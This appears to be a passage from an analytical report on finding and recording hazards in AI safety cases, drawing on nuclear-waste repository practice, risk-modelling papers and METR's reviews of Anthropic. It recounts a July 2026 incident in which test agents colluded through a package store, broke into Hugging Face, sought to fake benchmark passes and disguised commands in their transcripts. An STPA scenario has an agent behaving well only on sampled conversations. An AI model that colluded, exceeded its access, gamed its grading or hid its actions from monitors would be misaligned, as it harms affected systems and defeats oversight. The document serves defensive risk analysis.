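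Touzet and colleagues propose risk modelling as an alternative: tracing the steps from a source of danger to a harm, then estimating the harm's likelihood and severity. Their example of an event tree starts with the release of an AI model that can create highly convincing phishing schemes. The tree then branches on whether someone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method and, if they do not, whether the attackers compromise critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to a widespread power failure. They suggest that developers build such risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

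The tree shows where a safeguard could interrupt an attack, but it does not help anyone choose its starting event, so an analyst who never thinks of phishing will not draw this tree. The paper recommends other techniques for choosing starting events, including checklists used early in design, but these don't test whether the list of events is complete either.

Specialists in conventional safety engineering would blame how AI researchers use safety cases rather than safety cases themselves. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that safety management always begins by defining the system and identifying its hazards, and that engineers then continue the safety case throughout the system's life. Most AI safety cases instead concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. The paper compares this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe to fly because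 of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in tests.

The two groups agree on the practical point that somebody must look for hazards before arguing that they are under control. A safety case that follows Feakins and colleagues' advice would include a hazard record much like a repository's. A safety case written only to justify a release might mention only the hazards its writers chose to discuss.

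### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment tried to adapt methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries. They first classify the system's "aspects", which are its capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects, and its affordances (what its tools and access allow it to do). Assessors then look for hazards related to each aspect. If they find none for an aspect, that may mean they missed one, as with a gap in DOE's classification by feature and process at Yucca Mountain. Next they trace pathways forwards from an aspect to a harm and backwards from a harm to its possible causes. They record their evidence and assumptions for every risk, and a workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

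The assessors estimate severity and likelihood in broad bands, since nobody has the data for exact figures. Touzet and colleagues describe six bands for severity, up to global catastrophe, and nine for likelihood. Together these make 54 combinations, which a matrix sorts into ten levels of risk. For likelihood, the method uses a chain of three probabilities:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

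As a made-up example, suppose there is a 50% chance that a model can plan an attack on a water supply, a 2% chance that someone uses it to do so if it can, and a 10% chance that such an attempt causes serious harm. The result is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in 1,000. The assessor would enter the band that contains this figure instead of the figure itself.

Broad likelihood bands avoid false precision, but they make it easy to repeat the splitting problem from Yucca Mountain. If each band covers a factor of ten, dividing one scenario into ten equally likely variants moves each variant down a band. The report card is then reliable only if the assessor adds the variants' likelihoods together again.

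Wisakanto and colleagues claim systematic coverage of hazards, but they also describe their procedure as sampling the hazards near each aspect, which is a weaker claim because a sample can miss some. They acknowledge that no current method can provide complete safety guarantees, and they recommend adding an ample buffer to the estimates to account for unforeseen risks. The buffer serves the same purpose as Kaplan and Garrick's row for "other" scenarios, and nobody has a good way to decide how large it should be.

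The method's record of assumptions would still clearly improve on most current reports. A reader could see which estimates depended on, say, a test of hacking ability, and revisit them when a newer model did better on the test.

### Tracing loss of control

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from how people control a system, and not from a list of dangerous abilities. Engineers in other industries have used it for years because it can find accidents in which every part works as intended. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply it to systems that contain AI. The analysis has four steps:

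1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who controls what and how they learn what is happening.
3. Look for unsafe control actions. A controller may fail to act when necessary, act when it is unnecessary, act at the wrong time, or keep an action going for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out why each unsafe action might occur.

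The worked example is an intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chat messages and flag plans for bombings. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded place, and the hazard is a threat that nobody identifies. Human supervisors check samples of the flagged and unflagged conversations, compare the agent's flags with other intelligence, and adjust the agent when needed.

The analysis produces 13 scenarios. In one, the agent predicts which conversations the supervisors will sample and behaves well only on those, so they overestimate how many threats it catches. In another, the agent has found better warning signs than the terms the supervisors chose. The supervisors notice it ignoring their terms and correct it, which makes the system less safe even though they are doing their job. The second scenario would be hard to find by listing things that can break.

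Five of the 13 scenarios concern the supervisors, who may rely on the agent too much or miscalculate its error rate. STPA includes the controllers in the diagram from the start, which makes it harder for an analyst to leave out their errors, as DOE did at WIPP.

The third step also makes some gaps visible, because the analyst should check every control action against each of the four ways it can go wrong. In the example, supervisors can adjust the agent in five ways, such as adding new search terms, and can also shut it down. A full grid for these six actions would have 24 cells. Barrett and colleagues present only four unsafe actions, and three of these involve taking the agent out of service, which is missing from their initial list of five. They offer the example as a demonstration, so the omissions are not a serious fault, but they show how a reviewer could use the grid to find gaps and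 that the method depends on somebody filling it in.

The authors say that, to their knowledge, no hazard analysis technique can guarantee finding every path to loss of control. They list what they left out, including collusion between AI agents, people who deliberately undermine the controls, and automated controllers that themselves use AI. The first two are among the threats that matter most in practice, and agents in an OpenAI evaluation coordinated an attack on another company in July 2026. Because the paper lists these exclusions, readers at least know that they still need analysis.

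Barrett and colleagues also published a table of general causes of loss of control for analysts to use as prompts. They suggest the community could develop such tables together and share them publicly. The NEA did something similar for waste programmes, but Barrett and colleagues' table is only a first draft and covers one simple kind of control system.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a California non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed how developers reason about particular risks. In early 2026 it ran a pilot study of the risk that AI agents working inside AI companies might act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR reported that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the study noted otherwise.

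METR has also examined the part of Anthropic's risk reports that covers automated AI research. The danger is that AI systems speed up the development of more powerful systems until people can no longer keep the risks under control. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. METR also found that the argument missed the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially at an earlier stage than Anthropic had considered.

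The last criticism is a rare example of an outsider finding a missing threat in a developer's analysis. METR could find it because Anthropic had written out its argument, but much of the evidence was not public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and the survey, and that METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic.

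METR got much closer access for its next review. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on test results, computing power and staffing. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

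METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The uncertainty was large. One index of test scores gave a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable analyses of the scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4.

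### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. The central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

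The public statement was literally consistent with the central estimate, but it understated the acceleration by leaving out how close that estimate was to a factor of 2 and how uncertain it was. The omission matters because crossing a threshold triggers precautions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader of Anthropic's public report could not tell that one indicator was within about 1.5% of a factor of 2.

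The November reviews gave outsiders a better account of the conclusion but little more of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

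Anthropic's reason is serious, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk METR was assessing. The table is a sensible compromise because it shows readers what kinds of evidence they are missing, but they still can't check METR's interpretation. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer with the same access might have reached a different estimate.

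These reviews also covered only one subject, which Anthropic had already identified. They are good evidence of how well a developer assesses a threat it has listed. To find out what is missing from the list, METR or another reviewer would have to examine how Anthropic chose its subjects.

### Reviewers inside the companies

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since made closer access for outside evaluators more formal. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

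OpenAI made a similar announcement in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Reviewers inside a company can learn things that are missing from published records, such as whether staff raised a threat in a meeting and then dropped it. The EPA had less access, since it worked mostly from documents that DOE chose to submit. But these reviewers cannot stop a release, whereas the EPA could refuse to certify WIPP. An agreed scope can also keep reviewers from considering some threats, much as the EPA dismissed comments about human error at WIPP because they fell outside its decision. It would help if the reviewers could report on the scope itself and publish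 a list of the subjects they were not asked to examine.

### What has an AI counterpart

The table compares the parts of a repository record with the closest current practice in AI.

| Part of the repository record | Closest AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Master list | The European code's 37 sources of risk; the MIT repository | Developers need not link their own lists to either, entry by entry |
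| List of everything considered | The list each developer compiles under the code | Its report need not show the discarded candidates |
| Reason for each exclusion | OpenAI's 2025 tests for tracked categories | The reasons cover broad categories, not single threats |
| Scenarios | Required by the code | Developers choose the number and detail |
| Scenarios fixed by the regulator | None in the code | |
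| Regular renewal | Updates every six months for the most capable models | Most of the contents go only to the AI Office |
| Detailed outside review | METR's work at Anthropic | One subject at a time, with much of the evidence redacted |
| Public comments that the regulator answers | None in the code | |

AI threat reviews are renewed more often, at least on paper, than WIPP's certification, which lasts five years. Reviewers can also test a model directly, which nobody can do with a closed repository. AI practice is furthest behind in recording discarded threats. At WIPP, an outsider can look up any of about 150 excluded entries and dispute the reason for excluding it. None of the AI sources described here offers an equivalent.

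Closing this gap should take relatively little work. A developer that follows the code already compiles a list of candidate risks and decides which to keep. It would only need to write down why it discarded each of the others and decide how much to publish. Some reasons would have to stay confidential because they might help an attacker, but the AI Office and embedded reviewers could still read them.

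## A worked threat register for an AI system

A developer could start by recording discarded threats for a single system. For example, an AI company might run thousands of coding agents inside its research network. Each agent works on its own task in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and a program grades the result. Agents can install software from an internal package store but have no direct access to the internet.

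The register below is an illustration for a fictional company, but most of its entries have real sources. Many come from an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and three outside researchers studied it for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Other entries come from the European code, from Wisakanto and colleagues, and from a hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

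### Twelve entries

| Entry | Source | Decision | Reason | Owner | Reopen if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feature: all jobs share one credential for the package store | OpenAI | Keep | One misused credential exposes every job | Infrastructure security | Every job has its own credential |
| 2. Feature: agents can write to the package store | OpenAI | Keep | Agents can leave files for one another | Infrastructure security | The store becomes read-only |
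| 3. Feature: agents may change released products | The company's access rules | Drop | No agent in this network has permission | Product security | Any job gains that permission |
| 4. Event: a task has no legitimate solution | METR | Keep | Agents look for other ways to pass | Evaluation team | Staff have solved every task themselves |
| 5. Event: a configuration error opens a route to the internet | OpenAI | Keep | Agents try many routes and may find it | Network security | Agents lose all network access |
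| 6. Event: a new model replaces the current one | Wisakanto and colleagues | Keep | Abilities and habits may change overnight | Model testing | The company stops changing models |
| 7. Event: staff let a suspicious job continue | OpenAI | Keep | The person on call may not recognise the danger | Incident response | Alerts halt jobs automatically |
| 8. Event: agents overload a shared service | OpenAI | Drop | An outage delays work but harms nobody | Infrastructure operations | An outage lasts more than a day |
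| 9. Event: one agent breaks into the hardened network that stores the models | AISI | Drop | The current model never solved AISI's hardest test | Model testing | A candidate model solves the test, or entry 6 occurs |
| 10. Process: training rewards pleasing the grader | OpenAI | Keep | Agents repeat whatever earned a reward, including cheating | Training team | Reviews of two successive training runs find no rewarded cheating |
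| 11. Process: agents on separate jobs cooperate | The European code | Keep | A group can do things that one agent cannot | Monitoring team | Jobs no longer share any service |
| 12. Process: agents alter their own records | METR | Keep | Staff may rely on a false record | Monitoring team | A separate system keeps the records |

The last column covers kept entries as well as dropped ones, because a kept entry takes up somebody's time and may stop mattering. Each entry's owner has to notice when its condition comes true. The condition for entry 9 mentions entry 6 because a new model could undo the reason for dropping it. DOE's record for WIPP had no such link between radiolysis and the gas from microbes.

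An outsider could object to entry 8. On 4 July, OpenAI's agents sent so much traffic to its package store that it stopped working. The outage itself did little harm, but the staff who investigated it found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the store. The fictional company could miss a similar warning sign if the outage lasted less than a day, so it should reopen the entry after any outage that agents cause.

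The company kept entry 11, but the entry is too broad for this to mean much. Agents could cooperate through the package store, an outside website or comments in shared code. METR found that the agents in the July incident used several channels besides their main one. The entry's owner would have to list the possible channels before the company could say it had dealt with the threat.

### Scenarios from both directions

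Analysts working bottom-up could start with entry 4, a task that has no legitimate solution. The agent has learned in training to seek a pass by any means (entry 10), so it explores its surroundings and finds it can write to the package store (entry 2). It leaves a request for help there, and agents on other jobs reply (entry 11). One of them finds a configuration error (entry 5), and the whole group reaches the internet.

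If each of the nine kept entries either happens or doesn't, there are 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The company can't study them all, but it could fill in an interaction matrix of 9 × 8 = 72 cells to find out which entries make others worse. Figures from OpenAI show how large these effects can be. Its agents were attempting a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which (22%) no model had ever answered correctly. But 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Multiplying the probabilities of entries 4 and 11 as if they were independent would greatly underestimate the chance of both happening.

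Top-down analysis starts from the safety functions. The targets in this table are made up, like the company.

| Safety function | Target | Entries that threaten it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents stay isolated | No unapproved messages between jobs or to the internet | 1, 2, 5, 11 |
| Agents have only the access they need | No agent holds administrator rights | 1, 5, 6, 10 |
| Records show what agents did | Every recorded command is the one that ran | 12 |
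| Staff can halt a job | The job stops within an hour of an alert | 7, 12 |

Staff might fail to halt a harmful job because the alert comes late or because the person on call thinks the job is harmless. They might also stop the job but leave behind the files it had stored, and other agents could then carry on from them. This last possibility has happened but is missing from the register, so the company should add it as a thirteenth entry. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in a test on 19 July, another internal OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to create a new administrator credential.

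Analysts can also assume that isolation has already failed, without saying how, and ask how quickly staff would have to act. In July, the agents took under 13 hours to go from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access in several parts of its infrastructure. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, 11 days after the agents first reached the internet. The company's one-hour target would not have helped, because it runs from the alert. A better target would limit the time between the failure of isolation and the halt, and the company could test it by staging a breakout without warning the staff on duty.

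### Threats dropped for lack of ability

Repository analysts can drop an entry as improbable, but AI developers seldom have usable probabilities. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modelling an AI system to modelling a control system whose logic might rewrite itself during operation, and they consider standard failure-rate calculations insufficient. It is often easier to argue that the models can't carry out the threat, as the company does for entry 9, which, if true, removes the need to estimate how often they would try.

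Such reasons go out of date. AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026, AISI reported the first full success on The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company network. It then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company network with stronger security. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range's design went through threat modelling and a security review, and AISI planted no route for an attacker to find.

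The table also uses figures from two news reports, Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* and EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

| Range | Model | Full successes |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
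| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

An infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

Suppose the fictional company uses GPT-5.6 Sol. Its reason for entry 9 is still true, since that model never solved the range, but the reason would fail as soon as the company switched to either newer model. AISI published all three Zero Energy results on the same day, so the evidence for the exclusion was already out of date when it appeared. The NCSC responded much as the owner of a register entry should. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

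The result does not prove that GPT-6 Astra could break into a real developer's most protected network. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was actively defending the range, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. But a company that wants to drop a threat needs evidence that its models can't carry it out, and after this test it no longer has that evidence. OpenAI took a similar approach while preparing Astra. It said it could not rule out its "Critical" level of cyber ability, which covers models that can attack hardened targets without human help, so it strengthened its testing of safeguards.

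Even for a model that has failed a test, lack of ability is a weaker reason than it seems, partly because a model can get far more attempts in deployment than in testing. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28 probability of failing 12 times in a row. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July. If each of 10,000 agents had a one in 1,000 chance of breaking out, the company should expect about ten to succeed.

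Testing a single agent is also a poor way to learn what a group can do. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but OpenAI found that agents using it had taken part in the Hugging Face break-in. One reproduced a technique that another agent had worked out, and a second used a stolen credential it had found on the message board. METR thought the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Ability also depends on reasoning effort. OpenAI's agents were more likely to join the message board when they were allowed more reasoning.

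The company could make entry 9 safer by reopening it before any model completes all 32 steps of The Last Ones. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 on average in April, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. If the condition for reopening had been completing half the steps, Opus 4.6 would already have met it. The entry should also record how many attempts the testers made, how much computing each attempt used and whether the agents could share what they found.

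Some exclusions may still be reasonable. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any challenge in the "Elite" class. A developer could exclude a threat that required such skill, but it should set an early expiry date for the exclusion, because the success rate on the lower "Hard" class rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra.

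Exclusions that concern outside attackers need a different expiry date. A developer might argue that criminals lack a dangerous ability because only the leading companies' models have it, but this stops being true once a model that anyone can download has it too. In 2025, AISI found that downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones in hacking. It later measured a smaller gap, but warned that the newer figure did not predict whether downloadable models would match the most recent advances. These exclusions should therefore expire after six months at most unless somebody renews them, compared with the five years between WIPP's renewals.

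### Estimating how many threats are missing

None of this helps with threats that nobody wrote down. One way to estimate their number is a method biologists use to count the fish in a lake. A biologist catches some fish, marks them, puts them back and later catches a second batch. If two-thirds of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about two-thirds of all the fish.

Suppose the company asks two teams to list threats without consulting each other. One team lists 40 and the other 30, with 20 in common. The first team found 20 of the second team's 30 threats, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all threats, the total N is:

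N = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the teams listed 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different threats, so if the total is about 60, about ten are missing. This method, which biologists call capture-recapture, gives only a rough estimate with numbers this small. Even if its assumptions hold, chance alone leaves a range of about 50 to 70 for the total, so anywhere from almost none to 20 threats might be missing.

The most important assumption is that the second team is as likely to find a threat the first team found as one it missed. Two teams that have read the same sources will violate it. Suppose there are 100 threats. Teams that worked independently and found 40 and 30 of them would have about 12 in common, and the formula would correctly give 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. If both teams had copied from the same published list, still finding 40 and 30 threats, the overlap might rise to 20 and the estimate would drop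 to 60. If both teams copied the same 40 entries and added nothing, the formula would give 40 × 40 / 40 = 40, which would suggest that the list is complete.

Repository catalogues derived from the same earlier lists have the same problem. Independent searching would not remove it entirely, because some threats are harder to imagine than others. If 40 of the 100 threats are ones neither team could imagine, the method can estimate only the other 60. The estimate would instead be much too high if the company told one team to consider only network security and the other only training, because their lists would overlap very little.

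Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the 1990s to estimate how many faults remain after several reviewers have separately inspected the same design or code. These estimates also tend to be too low, since some faults are hard for every reviewer to spot. But later testing and use reveal many of the missed faults, so engineers can check how far off their estimates were. A fault also usually has a definite place in the code, which helps show whether two reviewers found the same one. Two teams listing threats have to decide whether "agents share files" and "agents cooperate" are the same entry, and merging or splitting entries can change the estimate.

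The company could still treat an estimate of 20 missing threats as a good reason to keep searching, though an estimate of zero would not be a good reason to stop. To get the most from the method, the company should choose teams with different training, keep published lists away from them until they have finished, and have someone outside the teams match the entries.

### The July 2026 incident

A more direct check is to take an incident and look for it in lists published beforehand. The Hugging Face incident is a good case because there are two detailed accounts of it.

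OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit known software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to test the limits of the models' abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but METR found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through the shared package store. Between 8 and 13 July these agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

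Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as set. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark scored them, so that they could fake a pass. They believed a program would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. OpenAI had no such check, and the agents could have passed with answers they had worked out in the first few hours. Some also practised disguising the commands in their transcripts. METR found small tests of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it examined.

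METR's account is limited because its three researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, even though agents running that model had taken part in the attack. They caught the model making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible, but OpenAI's models failed to solve only 22%. OpenAI did not check which flaw an agent had exploited, so some of the recorded solutions may have used forbidden routes.

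### What earlier lists contained

Four lists from before July 2026 offer a small test: the European code, Wisakanto and colleagues, Barrett and colleagues, and METR's May report on agents inside AI companies. METR warned that one agent might insert bugs for others to exploit, according to BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, a summary of the May report. Another summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, says that agents cheated in at least 16% of their successful runs on tasks requiring eight hours or more.

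| Element of the incident | Closest earlier entry |
|---|---|
| Agents find and exploit unknown flaws | Wisakanto and colleagues: AI systems that discover vulnerabilities by themselves |
| Agents cheat instead of solving the task | Wisakanto and colleagues: unforeseen ways of meeting an objective; METR's May report |
| Agents cooperate against their instructions | The European code: "colluding"; METR's May report |
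| The network has security weaknesses | The European code: weak infrastructure security |
| Staff see a warning but don't stop the run | Barrett and colleagues: a controller that fails to act |
| Impossible tasks drive agents to look for other routes | No clear match |
| Agents turn a package store into a message board | No clear match |
| Agents act on a false belief about how they are scored | No clear match |
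| Agents risk failing their own tasks to help the group | No clear match |

The four lists covered the general dangers well, but covered poorly the particular conditions that brought them together. A developer that had checked its plans against all four would have found collusion, cheating and hacking, but nothing that clearly connected them to a package store or a faulty benchmark. This gap is understandable, since there was little reason for the lists to cover one company's test network. A site-specific FEP catalogue is supposed to fill it, as SKB's own list did alongside the NEA's.

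The combination does not clearly appear in any of the four lists. Four lists are too few to show that nobody foresaw it, especially as the MIT repository is not among them. But the incident surprised people who were well placed to expect it. One of the three investigators described their reaction in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and OpenAI called the combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents "a rare and unexpected confluence of events".

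The description "rare" is hard to accept because the three conditions were common and made one another more likely. More than a fifth of the benchmark's tasks had never been solved by any model, so thousands of agents probably faced one. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent, and an agent that keeps working on an impossible task has more time to find the message board.

### Warnings before the attack

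The combination was also less unexpected inside OpenAI by July than it would have been in April. OpenAI's report describes a series of earlier events:

- On 12 and 13 May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in the package store.
- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the package store as a message board, but those on call advised that the run did not have to stop.
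- On 5 July, after the outage, staff found that the package store had an administrator-level breach and took it offline.
- On 7 July, the tests resumed. By the next day agents had built a new message board and reached the internet through a different flaw.

A register would have helped only if someone had acted on it. If OpenAI had dropped cooperation between agents as improbable, it should have reopened the entry after the notes in May and again after the alert in June. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realise how significant the message board was. If that threat had had a named owner, the people who saw the messages would have known whom to tell, but the owner would also have needed the authority to keep the tests from restarting.

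The fictional company's register does not prove that a better list would have prevented the attack, because it draws on the incident itself. Even with hindsight, it omits one of the conditions of the attack, that OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test. OpenAI later found that when its models ran with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT, they could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym.

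The register's reopening conditions would also have caused trouble. Before restarting the tests, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs, which is close to the condition for reconsidering entry 1. An owner might then have dropped that entry and felt safer, even though the agents could still write to the package store, many of their tasks were still impossible, and training had already rewarded some agents for using improvised channels.

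## Why adaptive adversaries defeat fixed lists and fixed probabilities

When OpenAI's staff took the package store offline in July 2026, the agents lost their message board but soon built another. Nothing in a repository adapts like this. If DOE strengthens a shaft seal at WIPP, water may still get in some other way, but it does not search for one. The chance of an earthquake also does not depend on what DOE writes about earthquakes.

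Analysts can learn from a site's past because rock does not respond to the safety assessment. Galson and colleagues explain that DOE expected natural processes at WIPP to have little effect over the next 10,000 years if they had had little effect on the region in the past. That reasoning is much less reliable with an adaptive adversary, meaning a person, group or AI system that observes the defences and changes its behaviour in response. Burglars who have always come in through the windows may try the door once the owner bars the windows.

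### An attacker with three routes

Suppose attackers know two ways into a computer network. Route A works 30% of the time and route B works 10% of the time. In the past, 80% of attacks used A and 20% used B, so the chance that an attack succeeded was:

0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26

The defender now strengthens route A until it works only 5% of the time. An analyst who keeps the old 80:20 split calculates a new figure:

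0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06

On paper the defender has removed more than three-quarters of the risk. But attackers who notice the change will switch to B and succeed 10% of the time. One of them may also find route C, which is not on the defender's list and works 40% of the time. If attackers then switch to C, attacks will succeed more often than they did before the new defence. Someone might have found C anyway, but attackers had less reason to look for it while A still worked.

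More data on past attacks would not have helped. It would have made the estimate of the 80:20 split more precise, but the split was about to change. It also would not have revealed a route that nobody had used.

Gaps in a list also matter more when someone is searching for them. Suppose a system has 100 possible routes, and the defender has listed and closed 95 of them. If attacks arrived at random, like meteorites, only 5% would come through one of the five open routes. An attacker who tries the routes one by one in random order, crossing off each failure, will on average find an open one after about 17 attempts:

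(100 + 1) / (5 + 1) ≈ 16.8

If the defender had missed just one route, an attacker would still need only about 50 attempts on average to find it. A catalogue that covered 99% of the relevant processes would be a remarkable achievement in geology, but it offers little protection against an attacker who can make 50 attempts in an afternoon.

### The American bioterrorism assessment

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ranked 28 biological agents by the risk that terrorists would use them. A National Research Council committee reviewed the work and found problems ranging from mathematical mistakes to the way DHS had modelled terrorists (*Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, National Academies, 2008).

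DHS had taken its method from studies of reactor accidents. *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, the National Academies committee's chapter on the method, describes an event tree with 17 stages. Five stages were chances for the authorities to detect or stop the attack. The other 12 were choices by the terrorists, such as the target and the agent. DHS treated these choices as random events and asked experts, most of them from one research institute, to estimate the probability of each option. The largest tree for a single agent contained 192,928 scenarios.

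The committee objected that terrorists choose options because they expect them to work. If scientists discovered that an agent was far more harmful than previously thought, DHS would raise its casualty estimate, but the model's probability that terrorists would choose that agent would stay the same. The probabilities would also stay the same when terrorists saw a new defence and reacted to it. The committee wanted DHS to calculate the probabilities from what terrorists want and can see, instead of requiring them as inputs.

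One of the mathematical mistakes shows how much a fixed probability can hide. DHS allowed for terrorists who succeed once and then attack again. If each further attack succeeds with probability λ, and the series ends at the first failure, the expected number of successful attacks is:

1 / (1 − λ)

With λ = 0.9, that makes ten attacks, whereas the formula DHS had used gave 1.25. Correcting the formula would not have been enough, because it would still assume that the tenth attack is as likely to succeed as the second. The committee believed that after any detected attack, even a failed one, all the probabilities in the tree would change.

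It recommended modelling terrorists as intelligent adversaries who observe American defences and pursue their own aims. Analysts would assume that the terrorists respond well to each possible defence, which gives a cautious estimate of the risk. It said this would not require predicting what terrorists will do.

### The argument over probabilities

*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) examines a formula that US agencies used to decide which sites to protect. In the formula, threat is the probability that someone attacks, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does.

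Multiplying these probabilities can give the wrong answer, as an invented example shows. One of two sites has a broken alarm. An attack on that site will certainly succeed, and an attack on the other will fail. The analyst doesn't know which site has the broken alarm, and reasonably gives each a 0.5 chance of being attacked and a 0.5 chance of being vulnerable. The estimated chance of a successful attack is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. But the attacker has watched both sites and picks the one with the broken alarm, so the true chance is 1. Each of the analyst's estimates was fair given the available information, but multiplying them wrongly assumed that the attacker's choice was independent of the alarm.

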